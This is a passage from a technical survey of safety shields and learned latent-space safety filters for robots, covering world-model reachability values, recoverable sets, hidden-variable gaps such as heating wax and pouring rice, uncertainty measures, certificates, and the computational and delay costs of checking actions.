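With this value of $\alpha$, adjusting $\lambda$ also has little practical effect. The margin in the worked example is the largest of the last 30 errors. Starting from the example's $\lambda$ of about 0.05, the formula would give a wider margin only after about 23 misses in a row. Until then, the margin changes only when new errors replace old ones in the list.

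Planning took 0.35 seconds per step with the shield and 0.28 without it, an increase of 25%. In the GC data, the detours mattered more than the added planning time because they nearly doubled the robot's travel time.

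## Filtering with learned world models

Most shields in the earlier sections need a list of states and a rule for how actions change them. For some tasks, nobody can write these down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The cameras do not show where the sweets are inside the bag, and it would be extremely hard to model how the soft bag, loose sweets, gripper and table affect one another. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled. The robot's filter therefore learns its states, transitions and test for failure from recorded images, movements and labels.

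### From camera images to a predicted failure

Such a filter has three learned parts:

- an encoder, which turns the latest observation and the previous prediction into a list of numbers $z_t$, the latent;
- a transition model, which predicts the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and an action;
- a failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which scores a latent above zero if it looks safe and below zero if it shows a failure.

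The encoder and transition model form the world model. In the Skittles task, the encoder divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, and the transition model uses the last three time steps. The latent replaces the belief used in the earlier sections, but it doesn't assign probabilities to named states, and no designer has decided what its numbers mean.

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. They labelled the visible failures by hand and trained the classifier to minimise

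$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, m - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max(0,\, m + \ell(z)).$$

The classifier incurs a penalty whenever a safe image scores below the margin $m$ or a failed one scores above $-m$.

### A learned safety value

The classifier recognises a spill only once sweets are on the table. To intervene in time, the filter needs a value that looks ahead:

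$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. If the predictions involve no chance, $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the current latent scores 0.8. Jerking the bag upwards leads to scores of 0.5 and then −0.2, while lowering it leads to 0.6 and then a steady 0.4. The value is 0.4, because the robot can still lower the bag. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

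This definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. The latent is too large for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model simulates. They use a version with a discount factor, which makes the calculation converge. The same training produces a fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that aims for the highest value. At each step, the robot then carries out

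$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \epsilon,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted result of the proposed action $a_t^{\text{task}}$.

A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a 28-step run that failed, the classifier flagged only the last image, but the value had turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%.

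For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter cut this to four, three of which involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition model had no data on how they move.

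Even when the world model is correct, the value averages over possible outcomes, so a good outcome can offset a bad one. If an action leads to a value of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.35, and a filter with the 0.3 threshold used for the Skittles would allow it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes, which would make it more cautious.

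### Changing the constraint while the robot is running

The classifier fixes what counts as failure before the value function is trained. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify failure later with an image of an unwanted outcome, such as sweets lying in one corner of a table. The filter encodes this image as $z_c$ and learns a value function $V(z; z_c)$ that depends on both the current latent $z$ and the image. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden outcome. A small extra network learns which latents count as similar for this purpose, and conformal calibration sets how similar a situation must be to the specified image to count as a failure.

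In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy stayed safe from 92.4% of safe starting positions, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Without the extra similarity network, the figure was 83.6%, because similarity in the raw latent did not match similarity in the relevant position. The method handles only the kinds of constraints that appeared in the world model's training data. The similarity network also needs detailed labels, which in these tests came from the positions of the car and of the objects on the table. Users also cannot use a picture to set a limit on something it doesn't show, such as temperature.

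### Prepared fallbacks and the recoverable set

A designer who already has a safe routine, such as braking or holding still, can use it instead of a learned fallback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) lets a learned policy act only if the routine could still keep the system safe afterwards. A state is called recoverable if the routine can keep the system safe from there. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) give the example of braking, where a state is recoverable if the robot can safely come to a stop.

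Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define the recoverable set formally. Let $F$ be the set of failures and $T$ a set of failure-free states that the system never leaves while it follows the fallback, such as standing still. From state $x_0 = x$, let the fallback run for $H$ steps through states $x_1, \ldots, x_H$. The recoverable set is

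$$C = \{x : x_0, \ldots, x_H \notin F \text{ and } x_H \in T\}.$$

For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. At that speed, the car is recoverable 3 metres from a wall but not at 2 metres, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

If the system is in $C$, refusing an action is safe because the fallback keeps the system in $C$. The fallback's path from $x_0$ avoids failure and ends in $T$. From $x_1$, the fallback follows the rest of that path and then takes one more step, which stays in $T$. So $x_1$ is also in $C$, and the same argument applies at the next step. For example, after 0.2 seconds the braking car is 2.1 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and needs only 1.6 metres to stop.

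Such a filter always has a safe action to substitute. The recoverable set corresponds to the winning region in the strict shields, but it depends on one fixed fallback routine. A car that could avoid the wall only by swerving counts as unrecoverable if its fallback is to brake. Under partial observability, the robot must also be able to carry out the routine using only its observations. Braking often meets this condition because it requires little knowledge of the surroundings.

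A filter that predicts the next state with a learned model can't guarantee that the state will be in $C$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore accepts states that are recoverable with high probability and adds up the permitted risks. If the permitted risk is 0.1% per step, for instance, the total over 100 steps is at most 10%. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead calibrate the filter so that the probability of accepting an action that would leave $C$ is at most $\delta$. Since a refusal keeps the system in $C$, the probability of leaving $C$ in one step is also at most $\delta$, provided that new hazards resemble those used for calibration.

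Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, apply model-predictive shielding to latents. Their filter simulates a whole sequence of proposed actions,

$$\hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k^{\text{task}}), \qquad k = t, \ldots, t+H,$$

and converts each classifier score into a failure probability $p_{\text{fail}}(\hat z_k)$. The robot proceeds if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

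Unlike Bastani's test, this one doesn't simulate the fallback. It could accept a plan that ends with the car 2 metres from the wall at full speed, because the crash would come after the last simulated step. Kim and colleagues reduce this danger by carrying out only the first 8 actions of each 16-action plan before checking again.

### Variables that the latent does not represent

In the two-door problem, the agent never sees the hazard, but the designer has listed its two possible positions, so the belief can give each a probability. Kim and colleagues call such a variable a known unknown. A learned latent has no such list. If the training data contain no trace of a quantity, nothing in training makes the latent represent it, so the quantity is an unknown unknown and the filter cannot represent uncertainty about it. For example, the latent of a world model trained on images of the two closed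 doors, without sound, would not encode which side the hazard is on.

The encoder can also discard something that the camera does show. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested this with a ball in a maze and a block that made the same action safe in one position and hazardous in another. They tested three filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. A filter that used the world model's ordinary latent never distinguished the two scenes in a pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs that the filter judged correctly to 10%, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels raised it to 86%. A separate encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but only if the sensors recorded it. The same paper also measures how many safe actions a filter rejects because of the latent it uses.

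Kim and colleagues divide the resulting failures into two types. In an estimation gap, the system's current safety cannot be determined from the observations. In a prediction gap, a failure can be detected from the observations once it happens, but not predicted.

### An estimation gap: heating wax

To create an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows that the wax has melted but not how hot it is, whereas an infrared camera measures its temperature directly. They trained one world model on images from the ordinary camera and another on images from both cameras, using 180 recorded runs in which the arm could move only up and down. They then used each model to train a safety value and fallback. In the test, the robot's normal behaviour was to leave the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter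 could prevent overheating.

The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

A simulation in the paper's appendix shows how a filter can learn to do nothing. A vehicle starts inside a hot area and must leave before it overheats, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it has left. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, where it overheated without ever looking burnt in the images, so the filter's classifier detected no failure. The filter that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

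To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty after it. The ratio $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$ is 0 if the observation provides no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. A lower bound is estimated by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measuring how well its probabilities fit new data.

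| Input | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.22 | 87.0% | 0.96 | 99.4% |
| Infrared camera (wax) or touch sensor (rice) | 0.80 | 96.9% | 0.22 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.85 | 97.9% | 0.97 | 99.5% |

Accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that labels every image safe is 90% accurate but removes no uncertainty about which images are unsafe. In the wax task, accuracy with the ordinary camera was 87%, but its images removed only 22% of the uncertainty.

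A further test measured how well each world model predicted safety 16 steps ahead. In the wax task, the camera-only model falsely predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. When the two models disagreed, the camera-only model was correct in about 6% of cases. In one recorded run, the arm lifted the pan off the heat and the camera-only model still predicted that the wax would overheat, so a fallback trained inside such a model would gain little by lifting the pan.

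### Knowing when to intervene and knowing how

Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received only ordinary images, so the robot needed no infrared camera in the test. During training, the model had to reconstruct infrared images as well as ordinary ones. The encoder's output still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the current label, because training cannot add information to an ordinary image. However, predictions of future safety improved. Their F₁ score, which combines the rates of false and missed alarms and is 1 for a perfect predictor, rose from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 with both cameras.

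The table shows how the three filters behaved in 20 trials each. The temperatures are approximate conversions from the infrared brightness that Kim and colleagues report. The second figure is the spread.

| Images used by the robot | Images used in training | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Average temperature when it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 15% | 69 ± 6 °C |
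| Ordinary | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 67 ± 4 °C |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 100% | 71 ± 1.5 °C |

With the third world model, the filter always lifted the pan, but often earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The filter with both cameras waited until the wax was close to the limit.

Deciding when to intervene and choosing a fallback depend on different features of the safety value. The filter intervenes when the value of the proposed action falls below $\epsilon$, and it chooses the action with the highest value as the fallback. If it overrates every action by the same amount, it intervenes too late but still chooses the right fallback. If it rates lifting the pan and leaving it as equally good, it has no basis for choosing between them, even when it intervenes at the right time. Kim and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement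 came from a better latent and how much from better predictions of what actions do. In a task this simple, a designer could also program lifting the pan as the fallback, so that the filter would only have to learn when to intervene.

### A prediction gap: pouring rice

In the rice task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either full of rice or empty, and more than five fallen grains counted as a spill. The camera shows a spill clearly once it happens, as the high scores in the first table confirm, but it doesn't show what is in the bottle beforehand. A touch sensor on the gripper gives evidence about the contents. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle, and trained one world model on camera images and another on images and touch.

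They then let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times without intervening and recorded the predicted risk of each action sequence that caused a spill. The camera-only model gave more than half of these sequences a spill probability below 0.2, while the model with touch did so for only one.

The hidden contents probably do not explain all of this optimism. If the robot tilted full and empty bottles in much the same way during training, an ideal camera-only model would give a steep tilt a spill probability of about 0.5. The problem was also hard to see in the models' overall accuracy. Over 16 steps, their F₁ scores were almost the same, 0.988 and 0.991, because most recorded moments were easy to judge. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

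To correct for the underestimated risk, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration on the 50 spills. They accepted a 12% chance of allowing an action sequence that causes a spill, which sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. This threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so with the camera alone the robot could pour only if the predicted risk was below 2%.

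| Bottle | Camera only: robot poured | Camera and touch: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (50 trials) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (50 trials) | 18% | 60% |

After calibration, both filters had the same error rate with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot poured in 18% of trials and the robot with touch in 60%. Calibration made the camera-only filter safer by making it refuse most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty, as one would expect if it cannot tell them apart.

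### Predictions outside the training data

A world model can also be wrong about things its sensors do show. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that prediction errors can accumulate over a simulated run, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Because the safety value is a maximum over actions, one overly optimistic prediction is enough to make a hopeless situation look safe.

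Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data had no runs in which the car entered a certain forbidden area. When the model had to predict such a run, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted latent looked ordinary, so checking it alone would not have revealed the error.

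Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks whether the world model has enough experience of the current latent and action together. It trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures their disagreement $u$. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, $u$ is low because the outcome is merely random. If they predict clearly different outcomes, $u$ is high because they lack data. The filter adds $u$ to the latent and uses a new failure score:

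$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(u_{\max} - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Any situation with $u$ above $u_{\max}$ now counts as a failure, and the safety value steers the robot away from actions that lead there.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 different positions. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of runs. The original latent filter reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%. UNISafe also intervened more often, overriding 38% of actions compared with 7% for the original filter, and 8% of its runs ended without success or failure, compared with 1%. A variant that did not separate randomness from lack of data failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

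Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$ by conformal calibration on familiar runs. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous situations it misses. They also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations. The wax task is probably such a case. The camera-only model's training data included many pans of wax, and networks trained on the same images could all make similar predictions without any of them representing the temperature.

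### Comparing predictions with what happens

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a scenario in which the networks' predictions were confidently wrong. A simulated car entered a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's measure of disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, a filter that checks whether successive safety values are consistent with one another, also failed, because the values were consistent even though the world model behind them was wrong.

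Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. After each step, their filter computes the distance between the predicted latent and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. From recent errors it derives a radius $q$, using the same self-adjusting rule that Sheng and colleagues applied to pedestrian predictions. It then rates the proposed action by the worst value near the predicted latent:

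$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

In the slippery area, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested the method on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, in 480 runs with four filters. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next-best filter. Each check took 40 milliseconds instead of 17 to 18, which still fits within the 67 milliseconds between the robot's actions. In a simulated arm task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the robot stalled, while the new filter completed more runs.

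The filter can react to an error only after detecting it, and Cao and Bansal state that it gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the latent error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real robot, this limit is a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, and it holds with probability 0.75. In a run of 100 steps, about 7 seconds, the error could therefore exceed the radius in 62% of steps and still be within the limit.

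### When a certificate on the latent holds for the real system

Measuring prediction error also cannot reveal a variable that never affects the latent. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that in some systems no method based on the latent can. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of state $x$, which is negative when the state is unsafe, and let $\varphi(z)$ be a safety score computed from the latent $z = E(x)$. The score is a certificate if it never overstates safety:

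$$\varphi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ that the system can reach.}$$

In the paper's example, the state has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$. True safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$ and grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. Take two runs with $x_1 = 0$ throughout. In one, $x_2$ stays at zero, so $h$ is always 1. In the other, $x_2$ starts slightly above zero, and $h$ falls without limit. The latent and the robot's actions are identical throughout both runs, and the world model predicts the latent perfectly in both. No certificate can exist, because it would give both runs the same score, and that score would have to stay below both values of $h$. No monitor of the latent and the actions can detect the failure either, however much of the history it uses.

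The proof applies only if part of the state is invisible to the encoder, grows by itself and can reduce safety without limit. If the possible harm levels off, a certificate exists, but it has to allow for the worst possible harm. The wax is probably closer to this case, because it cannot get hotter than the hotplate. A camera-only certificate could be based on the highest possible temperature, but it would then never allow the pan to stay on the heat.

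For cases where a certificate can carry over, Mootz and colleagues prove a bound that subtracts two margins. Suppose $\varphi$ satisfies the barrier condition from the section on uncertain sensors, with constant $\kappa$, on the learned latent model. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error in the model's prediction of how the latent moves, and $L$ the steepest slope of $\varphi$. For each latent value, choose one of the states that share it as a reference, and make sure that $\varphi$ does not overstate the safety of that state. Let $D(z)$ be the largest amount by which any other reachable state with the same latent can be less safe than the reference, and $\bar D$ the largest $D(z)$ of all. If the system starts with $\varphi \ge -L\gamma/\kappa$, then at every later time

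$$h(x) \ge \varphi(z) - D(z) \ge -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\kappa} + \bar D\Big).$$

The term $L\gamma/\kappa$ accounts for errors in the world model, and the fiber defect $D(z)$ accounts for information the encoder leaves out. The bound allows $h$ to fall below zero, so a designer who wants to guarantee safety has to build margins for both terms into the filter in advance.

A second version of the example shows how large the defect can be. The visible part $x_1$ stays at 0.5, so the latent score $1 - x_1$ also stays at 0.5. The hidden part shrinks at rate $a$ while $x_1$ pushes it up. With $a = 0.8$, true safety never falls below 0.1, but it falls towards zero with $a = 0.5$ and towards −0.5 with $a = 0.25$.

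For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a test that a designer can run before training any policy. Under some technical conditions, a certificate with a finite margin can carry over to the real system only if safety does not depend on any hidden component that grows by itself. In a nonlinear example, a pole balances on a cart and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and speed. In two runs with identical latents, the cart left opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9 seconds in the other.

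They also trained 60 encoders that compressed the cart's state into two numbers. Half had an extra training goal of keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent, which reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The latent model's error did not reflect this improvement and was on average slightly higher for the better encoders. The estimated margins left some region in which the certificate could indicate safety for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra goal, but for none of the 29 tested encoders trained without it. All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the comparison concerns what a certificate could prove, not how safely the carts moved. The estimates required the cart's true state, which a robot that relies on cameras does not have.

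## What checking before acting costs

A shield has costs even when it works exactly as intended. They fall into six groups:

- computation in advance, such as working out a winning region, training a safety value or labelling data;
- time per decision, while the shield updates its belief and tests the proposed action;
- refused safe actions, which the agent has to replace with less useful ones;
- getting stuck, when the shield blocks every action;
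- lost reward, when the agent reaches its goal late, by a worse route or not at all;
- lost information, when the shield blocks an action that would have revealed something about the hidden state.

If the agent sees the true state, a shield can block only the actions that safety requires it to block. Alshiekh and colleagues formalize this condition as minimum interference, and their shield meets it. When the state is hidden, the shield also has to block some actions that are in fact safe. In the two-door problem, a shield with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the right-hand door after one sound from the left, although that door is safe in 85% of such cases.

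### Computation in advance

The strict shields in the earlier sections took from a second to more than a day to compute. Learned filters can take longer. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that training a single filter for a robot arm took three to five days on one high-end graphics processor. The filter takes its safety constraint as a sentence naming the objects to avoid, so a user can change the constraint without training a new filter.

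### Time per decision

A strict shield updates its set of possible states and looks up the allowed actions in a table. A single-belief shield multiplies the belief by the transition probabilities, reweights the result, and adds up the score of each action. For the 16 states of TaxiNet, the first step takes at most 256 multiplications. The envelope shield solves a linear program for each of its limits and one more for each action it tests. A filter that simulates the future with a world model runs a neural network once for every simulated step of every candidate plan, so its computation grows with the number and length of the plans, not with the number of states.

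Scarbro and Mangal timed their shields on the same processor, including the belief update and the test but not the controller. In TaxiNet, the sampling shield took about 2,300 times as long as the single-belief shield, and the envelope shield took about 8,800 times as long. The sampling shield took 21 milliseconds in TaxiNet and 384 milliseconds in Refuel, which has 344 states.

Other recent papers report how long filters for vehicles and robots take to run. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) describes a filter for adaptive cruise control. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines a small model-based shield with a much slower world model that ranks possible actions. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a language model checks descriptions of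 a robot's camera images for hazards. The times in the table come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Check | Main work at each step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single belief, TaxiNet | one belief update | 0.009 ms | Scarbro and Mangal |
| Cruise-control filter | test of the proposed command | 1.6 ms | *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* |
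| Model-based shield | test on the robot's own computer | 14 ms | *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* |
| Sampling shield, TaxiNet | updates of up to 500 beliefs | 21 ms | Scarbro and Mangal |
| Latent filter, learned fallback | encoding of the camera images | 43 ms | Tabbara and colleagues |
| Envelope shield, TaxiNet | at least 32 linear programs | 83 ms | Scarbro and Mangal |
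| Latent filter, nearest safe action | the same encoding, then 200 candidate actions | 220 ms | Tabbara and colleagues |
| World-model decision | predictions for the candidate actions | 590 ms | *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* |
| Language-model hazard check | image description, then a language model | 20 s | *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* |

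The safety test is often the quickest part of checking an action. In the latent filter of Tabbara and colleagues, encoding the images took 42 of the total 43 milliseconds, and computing the safety value took less than half a millisecond. *CSF* (2026) reports that a complete call to its filter for humanoid robot movements takes 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds. But with one motion generator, preparing the references that the filter needs raised the time to generate a four-second movement from 1.6 to 7.6 seconds.

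A faster check can reduce reward. Tabbara and colleagues' robot arm chooses an action 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each check. The filter meets this limit if it switches directly to its learned fallback, but not if it searches 200 candidates for the safe action closest to the proposed one. In a three-block stacking task, the arm succeeded in 52% of runs with the search and 33% with the direct switch.

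Another solution is to keep the slow part out of the control loop. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the shield takes 14 milliseconds, and the robot applies it without waiting for the world model to finish. Moving the world model to a nearby computer cuts its median time from 590 to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of decisions then exceed the 300-millisecond limit and trigger a fallback on the robot. If decisions follow one another without a pause, this fallback occurs about every 40 seconds.

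### When a check is out of date

The situation can change while a filter is computing. The car in the previous section drives at 5 metres per second and needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it can still brake safely 3 metres from a wall. If a check takes 43 milliseconds, the car moves another 0.2 metres and still has room to stop. If the check takes 220 milliseconds, the car moves 1.1 metres and can no longer stop in time, even though the filter's answer was right for the position in the camera image.

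The relevant delay is also longer than the computation time. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the time from capturing an observation until the resulting action takes effect. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a full-scale vehicle. One driving model computed a plan in 1.03 seconds, but the median time from camera image to finished plan was 1.50 seconds because the system also had to convert images and wait for the next frame. These models plan driving and do not filter actions, but a filter using the same camera system would face similar delays.

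If the delay is known, a filter can test the state in which the command will take effect. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, do this for barrier functions. With a delay of $\tau$, a command that the controller sends at time $t$ has no effect until $t+\tau$, and the commands already on their way determine what happens before then. The filter therefore computes

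$$x(t+\tau) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(x(t+s),\,u(t+s-\tau)\big)\,ds,$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes, and applies the safety condition to this predicted state. If the delay is uncertain, the filter adds a margin for the prediction error, which is largest near the edge of the safe region.

This prediction works only if the system moves predictably. With pedestrians or other drivers nearby, the filter can only narrow the present state to a set of possibilities. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for this case in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. When observations arrive $\delta$ steps late, the shield has the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the $\delta$ actions the agent has taken since. It allows a new action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the others have done since then. The delay makes even a fully observed problem partially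 observed, with the possible present states forming a belief support.

In one test, a robot collects treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chases it. The first two rows of the table show averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The last row shows the time needed to compute a shield for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, in a simulation where each step lasts half a second.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
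|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Times the shield intervened | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Computing the pedestrian shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

With three steps of delay, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures and the shield intervened 34% more often.

### Simulators that wait

Many simulators pause while the agent computes, which hides the effect of delay. Tabbara and colleagues point out that their simulator waits for the filter, so results from the 220-millisecond version of the filter would not carry over to a physical robot that must act every 50 milliseconds.

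Pausing a simulation while an agent decides can hide collisions caused by the delay. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which choose actions from images and text, by having them guide an agent through crowded simulated streets. The agents reached their destinations in 91% of runs when the simulation paused for each decision and 94% when it kept running, but collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run. About 84% of the collisions in the running simulation happened while the agent was still deciding. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the lack of a pause may not explain the whole increase in collisions during actions.

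When the models reasoned for longer, collisions during actions fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, while collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. These models were choosing actions, not checking them, but a slow filter could have the same problem. It might lead to better actions and still cause more accidents, because stopping to compute is not a safe fallback when other people and vehicles are moving.

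The robot's behavior during the delay also matters. In simulated driving tests by Huang and colleagues, a car that repeated its last command whenever a new plan took more than 500 milliseconds collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they froze the camera image for up to 1 or 3 seconds at a time but kept supplying the current speed and position, the collision rate stayed close to normal. With a filter, using an old image may therefore be safer than repeating an old command, although the experiments did not include a filter.

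Some checks are too slow to work as filters. The language-model hazard check in the table took between 6 and 51 seconds, and the slower answers usually came after the robot had acted.

### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter's latent representation may not distinguish two situations, as with the rice bottles in the previous section. If an action is hazardous in one and safe in the other, the filter can block it in the first only by also blocking it in the second. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz et al.) shows how to measure this problem from recorded data.

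Each record consists of a latent, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if the fallback could no longer keep the system safe after the action, and "safe" otherwise. In a continuous latent, hardly any two records coincide exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe records that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe records and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

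$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, including the $a_j$ safe records in each. These safe records add up to the numerator of $D_0$, so the share of safe records it refuses is at least $D_0$. No better general bound exists, because a filter that refuses only these cells refuses exactly this share.

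Tolerating a small share of missed hazards can let a filter allow many more safe actions. For example, suppose that one cell holds 90 safe records and no hazards, a second holds 60 safe records and 1 hazard, and a third holds 50 safe records and 20 hazards. The overlap is 55%, because 110 of the 200 safe records are in cells that also contain hazards. If the designer accepts missing the one hazard in the second cell, which is about 5% of all hazards, the filter needs to refuse only the third cell, which holds 25% of the safe records.

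The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It would be 1 if a single cell held all the records and 0 if every record had its own cell. It is therefore a valid way to compare latents only when their cells are equally fine. A trained classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell, so a practical filter may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Refusals in the maze experiment

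Mootz and colleagues measured overlap in the maze experiment from the previous section, where a ball has to avoid the walls and a movable block. Each action is a series of five pushes, and the fallback is to brake. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball hit an obstacle, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards.

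They divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into 9, and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards. They then had each filter check a planner's actions as the planner steered the ball to a goal.

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs stopped | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 100% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
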